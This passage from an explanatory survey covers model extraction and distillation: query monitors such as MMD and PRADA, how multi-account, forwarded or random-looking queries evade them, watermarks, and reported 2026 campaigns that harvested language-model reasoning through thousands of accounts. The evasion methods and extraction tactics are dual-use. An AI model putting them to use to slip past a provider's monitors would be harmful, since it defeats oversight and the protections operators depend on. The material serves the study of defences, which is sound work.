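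MMD² = average *k*(*x*, *x*′) + average *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 · average *k*(*x*, *y*).

Here *x* and *x*′ are different prompts from the new batch, *y* and *y*′ are different prompts from the honest traffic, and *k* measures how similar two prompts are. The result is close to zero if both sets cover the same mix of topics. Liu and colleagues set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of the results from comparing two honest batches. The table shows the percentage of batches flagged for each share of attacker prompts.

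| Detector | No attacker | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3 | 59.0 | 93.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3 | 18.9 | 25.4 | 58.2 | 66.3 | 77.8 |

PRADA did even worse on text with its original decision rule. It flagged 51.6 per cent of honest users and 49.0 per cent of attackers, so its alarms were useless for telling the two groups apart.

MMD needs large batches and reference traffic free of attack prompts. In a test on five of the fourteen pairs of attack and honest traffic, where 5 per cent of the prompts in each attack batch came from attackers, it caught 74.4 per cent of batches of 1,500 prompts but only 1.2 per cent of batches of 100. When attackers supplied 5 per cent of the reference traffic, the false alarm rate rose to 62.7 per cent. Attackers who chose less conspicuous prompts reduced detection at the 5 per cent level from 84 to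 70 per cent, but their surrogate model's agreement with the target also fell, from 78.3 to 70.1 per cent.

In many of these tests, the attack and honest prompts came from different collections, such as Wikipedia text and film reviews. A detector can separate those by topic without recognising extraction. Results on more varied traffic suggest that detectors succeeded partly for this reason. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, ran the same kind of test on public chat logs. The detector caught a campaign of mathematics questions in 60 per cent of weeks, with false alarms in 11.6 per cent.

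### Many accounts

An attacker can evade a detector that judges accounts separately by spreading queries across several accounts. PRADA doesn't test a client until it has more than 100 distances, and the 2019 detector needs 51 queries. If an attacker divided the 900 queries that copy a 64-feature linear classifier among 20 accounts, each would send only 45, and neither detector would run its test. Juuti and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with enough accounts can defeat PRADA. A shared store like Blacklight's solves this for attacks that send near-duplicate queries, but not for copying attacks whose queries are all different.

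Khilar studied whether a provider could find such a group from the queries alone, without payment or network data. The simulated attacker spread about 1,640 queries a week across 50 accounts, so each account sent about as many as an ordinary user. Monitors that judged accounts one by one caught at most 1 per cent of these campaigns.

Khilar's most reliable monitor summarises the topics each account asks about and measures how they differ from the previous month's traffic. It looks for a group of accounts that differ in the same direction, regardless of how large each difference is. This helps when attackers mix in ordinary requests, which shrink an account's difference but barely change its direction. Khilar fixed the method before testing it on 17 later weeks. The monitor caught every campaign that used questions from a mathematics dataset, and 50 to 57 per cent of those in which half the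 queries were ordinary requests. It raised false alarms in 1.9 per cent of weeks.

These results come from favourable conditions, with the attacker's accounts making up between 14 and 50 per cent of those in each test. Khilar found no monitor that was both sensitive and reliable when that share was 2.5 per cent or below, and an attacker with 50 accounts among 100,000 would have a share of 0.05 per cent. The monitor's detection rate fell from 98 to 32 per cent when an attacker increased the traffic slowly while it was still learning what was normal. The monitor also flagged honest customers every time they ran a standard mathematics test from ten accounts.

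Hiding does have a price. The least conspicuous campaign consists of real users' requests with a slightly larger share of useful ones. If ordinary users make a useful request with probability *p*, Khilar shows that an attacker sending *n* queries can add only about

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) *n* ln(1/α))

useful ones before a monitor with false-alarm rate α, which knows which accounts to watch, can expect to catch them. With *p* = 1.48 per cent, α = 1 per cent and twelve weeks of queries, this is about 51, on top of the 291 that ordinary users would have sent anyway. In the experiments, campaigns that escaped every monitor gave a small student model at most 42 per cent of the improvement that an undisguised campaign did. That figure rests on one student model and one mathematics test.

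An attacker who resells access and forwards real customers' requests may avoid this disadvantage. Suppose an honest group that behaves exactly like the attacker's accounts appears in half of all weeks. A monitor that raises false alarms in at most 1 per cent of weeks can flag that group in at most 2 per cent of the weeks when it appears, so it can catch the attacker at most 2 per cent of the time. Khilar didn't test forwarded requests, which may still differ from ordinary traffic in how an account's conversations relate to each other.

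### Queries that look random

Canetti and Karchmer showed in *Covert Learning* (2021) that an attacker can sometimes disguise chosen queries even with no real customers to imitate. Their algorithms learn decision trees over yes-or-no features, and parities, which report whether an odd number of certain features are present. To an observer, the queries look like random strings of bits. The attacker holds a secret that lets it interpret the answers, but an efficient observer who sees every query and answer learns nothing about the resulting copy.

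The disguise relies on a problem called learning parity with noise, or LPN. Someone picks a secret string of bits, such as 101, and publishes random strings, each with a bit that records whether the number of positions where it and the secret both have a 1 is odd or even. The string 110 shares one such position with the secret, so its parity bit is 1. If every published parity is correct, anyone can find the secret by solving linear equations. If a random 10 per cent are wrong, the equations contradict one another. Cryptographers believe that for long secrets, no efficient program can then find the secret or even tell the parities from coin flips.

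Karchmer used this in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2022) to show what a monitor of queries cannot guarantee. The argument goes as follows:

1. The monitor decides whether to serve a client by examining the client's queries, and it runs in a practical amount of time.
2. It serves honest clients, whose queries are random in a known way.
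3. If LPN is hard, no efficient program can distinguish the covert learner's queries from theirs.
4. The monitor is an efficient program. If it refused the covert learner noticeably more often than honest clients, it would be distinguishing them, and someone could use it to break LPN.
5. It therefore serves the covert learner, who copies the model.

The theorem covers decision trees whose size grows at most polynomially with the number of features. It assumes that LPN resists even subexponential attacks, which take far longer than polynomial time but less time than trying every secret. Karchmer also extends the method to some cases where features are independent but not equally likely to be present, though only for functions that depend on very few features.

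The premise about honest clients is the weakest one for real services. Words in an email depend on one another, and photographs look nothing like random bits, so a monitor could refuse random-looking queries without losing many customers. The theorem also doesn't cover neural networks or providers who check identities or payment details, and a polynomial number of queries can still be too many to pay for.

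Even a perfect monitor would not stop an attacker from learning passively from ordinary traffic, and copying a 64-feature linear classifier this way, to within 1 per cent error, costs only about 64 cents. Monitoring can therefore protect a model well only if the model is hard to learn from such traffic.

### Raising the cost

Rate limits stop only attacks that need enormous numbers of queries. Chen, Carlini and Wagner reported that Google's image service had a limit of 1,800 queries a minute. At that rate, the 900 queries needed to copy a linear classifier take 30 seconds, while the 5.3 billion needed to recover the exact weights of a small neural network take 5.6 years on one account. Higher prices have a similar effect. At $1.50 per thousand queries, copying the linear classifier costs $1.35 and a 5,000-query HopSkipJump attack costs $7.50, but recovering the exact weights costs about $8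 million.

In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022), Dziedzic and colleagues proposed making attackers do more computation than ordinary users. Before a user can read an answer, their computer must solve a puzzle, such as finding a number whose hash starts with a given number of zero bits. Each additional zero bit doubles the expected work. The provider uses a method from differential privacy to estimate how much information each query reveals, and sets harder puzzles for more revealing queries. This multiplied attackers' computing effort by up to 100 and ordinary users' by at most about two.

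Unlike adding noise, requiring users to solve puzzles keeps the answers correct. But attackers face extra work only if their queries are unusually revealing. An attacker who sends realistic inputs at random should face much the same puzzles as a customer. A very small computing bill may also still be small after a 100-fold increase.

### Proving ownership afterwards

A watermark helps a provider recognise a stolen copy of its model. The provider trains the model to give unexpected labels to a secret set of trigger inputs, then checks whether a suspect model gives the same labels. With ten classes, an unrelated model might match about 10 per cent of the triggers by chance. If a suspect matches 15 of 50, the probability of at least that many chance matches is about 1 in 14,000, assuming the triggers are independent. The provider can therefore still identify a copy that has lost most of the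 trigger labels.

Copies of a watermarked model often lose the watermark completely. *T2S* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a network may handle triggers, the inputs that reveal the watermark, with different neurons from those it uses for normal inputs, so an attacker who queries only normal inputs never copies that part. *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier method that makes the network process both kinds of input in similar ways. Owners could then claim ownership of a copy with 95 per cent confidence using fewer than 100 queries, and their own models lost less than 0.81 percentage points of accuracy on average.

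Mei and colleagues go further by simulating the theft during training. They repeatedly train a copy on the model's outputs, check how well it reproduces the triggers, and adjust the original model to improve the result. In a test on CIFAR-10, one pass through the training data with this method sharply increased how often a real copy reproduced the watermark. The original's accuracy fell slightly and then recovered. The method worked only on a model that had already learned its main task, and a model that started from random weights reached an accuracy of 36.5 per cent.

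*Dataset Inference* (Maini et al., 2021) introduced a way to identify stolen models without a watermark. The method checks whether the owner's private training examples lie unusually far from a suspect model's decision boundary, the same clue that label-only membership inference uses. The clue is weak for any single example, but combining it across many gives a much stronger result. On four image datasets, the method could identify stolen models with more than 99 per cent confidence while revealing only 50 training examples.

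That confidence can be misplaced. Szyller and colleagues, in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (2022), found that the test could wrongly flag an independent model as stolen if it was trained on different examples from the same source. They also found that a thief could avoid detection by adversarially training the copy, though this made it somewhat less accurate. An owner can run these tests only on a model they can query, so they can't catch a spammer who keeps the copy on their own computer and uses it to prepare messages that evade the original filter.

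## Deciding what an API returns and to whom

In 2019, researchers were able to copy a commercial spam filter because it attached its scores to the emails it checked. In 2026, American AI companies and the US government accused Chinese developers of copying language models through tens of thousands of accounts. Both cases depended on how much the provider put into each answer and who could get one. Those choices also affect auditors, customers and people turned down for loans, who often need the same scores and explanations that make copying easier.

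### A spam filter that gave away its scores

The email security company Proofpoint had a spam filter that wrote scores into each message's headers, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide. Researchers at Silent Break Security collected these scores and trained their own model to reproduce them. They used this copy to find words that earned good scores and to write emails that the live filter let through. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* reproduces this account from MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems. MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634* records the flaw in the standard catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

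Outsiders can't normally read the headers on someone else's mail. But Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains that some customers' servers accepted mail for addresses that didn't exist, then bounced it to the sender with the filter's scores still in the headers. Anyone who wrote to such an address could therefore use the filter as a prediction API that returned scores.

Proofpoint advised customers to reject mail for unknown recipients earlier, which stops the bounces. It said they could also remove the scores from the headers without weakening the filter. Customers mostly used the header to see scores in their other systems, so they lost little by removing them.

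Proofpoint rated the flaw's severity low, at 3.7 out of 10. It said that it updated its spam rules every five minutes and that most customers also used a newer engine, which adjusts its scoring for each recipient in real time. It added that the copied score was an intermediate result that the product didn't use directly to block mail. According to AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, however, the filter labels an email as spam if its overall score is too low. Proofpoint is better placed to know how its product works, but an intermediate score can still help a spammer if it influences the final decision. Proofpoint also listed every version of the product as affected.

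### Why few cases are on record

The ATLAS record classes the Proofpoint case as an exercise because researchers carried it out, and researchers were also behind other well-known cases. In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) made close copies of three commercial translation services and used them to find sentences that the originals mistranslated. In 2019, the security firm Skylight Cyber reverse-engineered the antivirus product Cylance and found text that, when added to malicious files, made most of the ones it tested look harmless. Public accounts of criminals copying a classifier through queries are hard to find.

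A lack of public reports is weak evidence that such attacks are rare. Researchers publish their attacks, but a spammer who has mapped a filter benefits from keeping quiet. The provider may never notice, because 900 label queries look like a small customer's ordinary use, and the attacker can then test evasive messages on a copy of the filter without contacting the provider again. A provider that does notice has little reason to announce the attack.

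On the other hand, many criminals may never have needed a copy of the classifier. A spammer who knows nothing about active learning can still send a million variations of a message and find out which ones arrive. The public record is consistent with either explanation.

### The 2026 campaigns against language models

Providers of language models have reported much more, partly because the campaigns against them are too large to miss. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting answers from its model Claude through fraudulent accounts and training their own models on them (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of similar conduct in a letter to US lawmakers (Uren, *America Won't Beat the Distillation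 Ecosystem*, 2026).

The US government had taken the companies' side in April, when a White House memorandum found that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running deliberate, industrial-scale distillation campaigns (cited in CNAS, 2026, a think tank report published in June). On 8 September, three security agencies issued an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). It added StepFun and Z.AI to the four companies Anthropic had named.

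OpenAI published *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* at the end of that month. The campaign's operators wanted protected reasoning, the model's record of how it worked through a task, which OpenAI withholds from customers. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI first saw low-level activity on 1 July and counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the campaign, the number of users sending such prompts had reached 15,000.

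| Reported by | Accused | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 |
| Anthropic, June | Alibaba | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 | About 1,150 |
| OpenAI, September | Moonshot AI, for part of the activity | 16,000 in two days | 4,000 | 4 |

When each user sends four prompts, a detector that judges accounts separately, such as PRADA, has almost no data on each one. Anthropic linked accounts largely through evidence outside the prompts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic, and the metadata of some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Khilar's monitors used only queries, so they lacked this kind of evidence.

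Anthropic also describes resellers that run large networks of accounts and replace any that it bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' prompts with unrelated customers' requests. Going by Khilar's argument, this kind of forwarded traffic would likely be hard to catch.

### What a distiller is looking for

An attacker who copies a spam filter looks for the point at which one more sales word changes the label. A distiller, who trains a student model to imitate whole answers, instead needs many good examples of the work the student should learn, such as fixing bugs or operating other software. A good answer to an ordinary request is already a useful training example, so the distiller doesn't need binary search to find one.

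Each answer also contains far more information than the single bit in a two-class label. The NSA, CISA and FBI refer to billions of tokens across millions of exchanges, which suggests roughly a thousand tokens per exchange.

Distillers still choose their queries, but by subject. Anthropic saw variations of a single prompt tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, all aimed at one narrow skill. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Similarly, in Pal and colleagues' earlier experiments with image classifiers, the pool of inputs mattered much more than the rule for choosing among them.

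One of the reported uses resembles an attack on a classifier. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria so that the grades could serve as training rewards. Claude was working as a labelling service, and Shafran and colleagues argue that most extraction targets do the same. But a distiller mainly needs correct grades, and borderline answers have no special value for that purpose.

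A developer may not have to send any queries. Resellers keep logs of their customers' requests and Claude's responses, and Uren reports that some sell these logs to Chinese model makers. The professors, students and programmers who wrote the prompts were using Claude for their own work, so no detector could have identified their requests as an attack.

### Disputed evidence

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic describes the kinds of evidence behind its February accusations but not the underlying records. Johnson notes that OpenAI's post gives no technical evidence for its claim that people working for Moonshot ran a "core cluster" of the activity, and that OpenAI declined to share more for security reasons.

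The government advisory contains at least one mistake. Its list of models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both came out after mid-2025, and R1 dates from the beginning of that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the claim can't be right as written.

The accused companies have said little in public. Open Magazine's *Anthropic Alleges Massive AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms Amid Pentagon Tensions* found no official statement from DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax disputing the February claims. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment in September but reported no answer.

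In July, US officials threatened sanctions over Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), answered that the accusations lacked any evidence and amounted to a double standard, because many American companies, which it didn't name, had distilled Chinese models. It also pointed to the very short time between the release of American models and Chinese ones. That makes it harder to believe that a developer built a whole model from a rival's answers, but those answers could still have helped in the last stage of training.

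After the September advisory, China's foreign ministry told the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", as Chan (2026) reports in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. Chen and Li, writing for the state-run Global Times, add that the advisory provided no evidence.

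Proof that distillation happened would not show how much it contributed to the Chinese models. The advisory calls distillation the core of the companies' strategy. Researchers interviewed for Shen (2026), *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, saw no evidence that it explained K3, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations. SiliconANGLE (2026) found similar doubts, and noted that Anthropic's complaint had won little public sympathy because the company had trained its own models on copyrighted material.

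### What holding back reasoning costs

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new measures had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 per cent. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), this figure refers to the reasoning tokens that distillers extract. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so any distillers it missed would make the measures look more effective than they were. Even a 99 per cent cut could leave distillers with a substantial amount of data. If the February campaigns had lost that share of their exchanges, about 160,000 would have remained, slightly more than the minimum Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek.

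In *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a report for a Chinese financial news site, 许 (2026) explains why Claude's reasoning is worth protecting. A student model trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8 per cent. The less detailed output made the copy worse but didn't prevent copying, as with a classifier that returns labels instead of scores.

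Filters that block extraction attempts also affect honest customers. 许 reports that Anthropic's filter wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1 per cent of requests. A company that sends 10,000 requests a day could see up to ten of them blocked, and Anthropic charges for blocked requests. Some developers also had to change their software. Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of traffic from distillers. It acknowledged that distillers are paying customers, which makes it easier for a provider to do nothing.

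In November, OpenAI described its layers of defence in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. In its internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei (2026), who reports these figures in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects to hiding the reasoning at all, because customers pay for those tokens and the reasoning is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. Customers who can't see it may not stop an agent until it has done something destructive.

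The government advisory also recommends subtly changing the answers sent to suspected distillers so that those answers are less useful for training. This is prediction poisoning applied to selected customers. It spares most users from wrong answers, but a customer whom the provider wrongly suspects may fare worse than one it blocks, because a customer who doesn't know about the changes won't know to complain or go elsewhere.

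### Comparing the options

Providers of ordinary classifiers have similar choices, and the experiments described earlier give a rough price for each. The table covers two targets, a linear classifier with 64 features and a small neural network with 20 hidden units, with queries priced at Amazon's old rate of $0.0001 each.

| Option | Cost to the attacker | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Full score | 65 queries for the linear classifier (under 1 cent); 5,410 for the network (54 cents) | None |
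| Rounded score | With two or three decimal places, a less accurate copy, but much better than one made from labels; with four or five, often no effect | Small; some close cases become ties |
| Label only | 900 queries for the linear classifier (9 cents); 108,200 for the network ($10.82) | They can't rank cases, choose their own threshold or tell a near miss from a clear refusal |
| Explanation | As little as one exact counterfactual for the linear classifier, or 65 with some distance measures | None if the explanation is accurate; they lose the reasons if the provider withholds it |
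| Vetted access | The same number of queries, plus the cost of passing the checks | Delay, paperwork and less privacy; some people can't qualify |
| Rate limit of 1,800 queries a minute | 30 seconds for 900 queries; 5.6 years for the 5.3 billion that recover a small network's exact weights | Large jobs take longer |

Withholding scores makes the attacker send 14 times as many queries for the linear classifier and 20 times as many for the network. But the more expensive of the two attacks still costs less than $11, and customers can no longer use the scores to sort cases by risk. Withholding scores is therefore a poor choice for a simple model unless customers only need the label. It makes more sense for a deep network that is already expensive to copy, where needing 20 times as many queries may deter an attacker.

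Rounding scores to two decimal places is easier to justify, because a bank that receives a fraud score of 0.87 instead of 0.8713 will hardly ever act differently. The security benefit is modest for linear models and larger for decision trees.

Limiting queries works better when the API returns only labels. Suppose a provider allows each customer 1,000 queries a day. Copying the small network would take five and a half days with full scores and more than 108 days with labels alone. An attacker with 50 accounts could cut the 108 days to just over two, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how well the provider can stop people from opening extra accounts.

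Vetting is meant to do this, but the market for access to American language models shows how badly it can fail. Uren, citing Zilan Qian's profile of that market, describes sellers who supply foreign phone numbers and fake identity documents. If the fakes don't work, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit real people to complete the checks in person. The access sells for 70 to 90 per cent below official prices, partly because sellers resell logs and free trial credits, and partly because they quietly substitute a weaker model.

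That market exists because many people want access to the same few models. Far fewer people want access to a regional bank's fraud classifier, so identity checks may work better there, though a fraudster who expects to steal a large sum can afford to buy a few identities. Vetting also ties queries to a person or company that the provider can sue.

A provider can give different callers different amounts of detail. The Proofpoint header did little harm where only the customer's own staff could see it, but became a problem when strangers could get it back in returned email. A provider could give anonymous callers a label, customers under contract a rounded score, and an auditor much more. The hard parts are deciding who counts as an auditor and keeping answers meant for one group from reaching another.

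### What auditors need

An auditor testing whether a lender's model treats people fairly has to send queries that look suspicious. The standard test uses pairs of applications that differ in only one detail, such as the applicant's name or postcode. A detector like Blacklight, which rejects near-copies of earlier inputs, would block the second application in each pair. Adding noise near the decision boundary also interferes with the test, because it changes decisions in exactly the cases where that detail might have made the difference.

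Auditors also learn far more from scores than from labels. Suppose a model makes a small deduction for one postcode, enough to change one decision in 500. With labels alone, an auditor who tests 1,000 pairs of inputs that differ only in postcode would expect about two changed decisions, which could easily be due to chance. With full scores, the deduction shows up in the first pair. Rounding the scores to two decimal places might hide it.

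In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that even unlimited queries can't support a thorough audit, because an auditor who sees only outputs has to guess why the system behaves as it does. With the weights and gradients, an auditor can search for failures more efficiently, examine the model's internal workings and test how it responds to further training. They also want auditors to see documentation, training data and the results of internal tests.

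Casper and colleagues discuss technical, physical and legal safeguards for giving auditors this access without opening it to everyone through a public API. For example, auditors could work in a secure environment that the developer controls, under contracts that forbid disclosure. The public API can then stay restrictive while a few people see everything, which removes much of the conflict between secrecy and inspection. But these arrangements leave out independent researchers and journalists, whom a provider has no obligation to admit and might prefer to keep away. The public API may be their only means of inspection, so every limit on it makes their work harder.

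### What people are entitled to know

People subject to a model's decisions often have a legal right to reasons. In the European Union, data protection law entitles them to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in a case involving the credit rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused someone a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that giving someone a complicated formula wouldn't be a proper explanation. It suggested that a company could instead tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result.

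That is close to a counterfactual explanation, which can reveal a whole linear model at once. The court did allow for trade secrets, but a company that considers the information protected must submit it to the data protection authority or a court rather than simply refuse to explain. The authority or court then weighs the company's interests against the individual's.

American credit law also rules out returning only a label. Under Regulation B, a lender that turns down an application and gives its reasons must state the principal ones specifically. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

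These duties probably reveal less than attacks that use counterfactuals suggest. Those attacks need exact counterfactuals, usually for inputs that the attacker invents. A loan applicant has one income and one credit history, which the bank checks, and typically receives a reason such as "debts too high in relation to income". That reason shows which way the applicant's figures would need to move, but doesn't locate the boundary. A group of applicants could pool their letters, but they would have only a small set of real cases, like a learner that can't synthesise queries. The risk is greater if a lender's website lets anyone enter an imaginary applicant's details and see the explanation.

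The EU's Digital Services Act also requires online platforms to tell users why their posts were removed, but it makes an exception for deceptive commercial content sent in high volume, because some people will misuse the explanation.

### Secrecy as a line of defence

Security engineers have long distrusted systems that are safe only while nobody knows how they work. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. By the same reasoning, a provider should assume attackers already know its classifier's decision boundary and ask how much harm they could do.

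A decision boundary makes a bad secret key because an attacker can learn it from the classifier's answers. An attacker can locate the boundary of a linear classifier with 64 features using 900 labels, whereas a good cipher can encrypt a great many messages without revealing its key. A boundary is also harder to replace. A cryptographer can swap a key for any other random string, but a provider can't pick a new boundary at random because it must still let legitimate mail through.

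The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2025, mentions limiting queries and detecting suspicious ones as defences against extraction, but warns that motivated attackers with enough resources can get around them. It also notes that differential privacy, in its usual form, protects the training data and isn't designed to stop someone copying the model.

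To withstand disclosure, a filter has to be hard to evade even for a spammer who knows exactly how it works. In the earlier filter with three features, the disguise with the lowest cost was to add quoted lines, at 0.8. If the provider drops that feature and leaves the other weights alone, the spammer has to remove all the capitals and some of the sales words, at a cost of 1.3. The filter is then harder to evade without keeping anything secret, but it will make more mistakes on real conversations, for which quoted lines were a useful sign. Providers can also add features that are hard to fake, such as how long a sender's address has been in use.

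Defenders of secrecy reply that no filter is perfect and that delaying attackers is still useful. Proofpoint's main response to the copied scores was that its rules change every five minutes. In Lowd and Meek's experiments, the easiest attack on a filter with Boolean features took a median of 9,000 emails. At one email a second, that would take two and a half hours, and a filter updated every five minutes would change 30 times. The attacker would be combining answers from 30 slightly different filters, and the disguised email might already be out of date when it was finished.

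Retraining protects best against attackers who make the smallest possible change. The disguised advertisement with quoted lines at *r* = 0.4 scores exactly 0.8, so it stops passing once an update lowers the threshold to 0.75. At *r* = 0.5 it scores 0.65 and still passes, at an extra cost of 0.2. An attacker can leave a similar margin against any small update. Large updates are rarer, because spam and ordinary mail don't change completely in five minutes, and a filter trained on similar mail usually learns a similar boundary.

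The value of keeping the boundary secret therefore depends on how quickly it moves and who else needs to know where it is. A spam filter's boundary moves often, and few honest senders need its exact position. A bank may keep the same credit model for a year, so an attacker who copies it in the first week can use the copy for the other 51. The bank must also give reasons to everyone it turns down.
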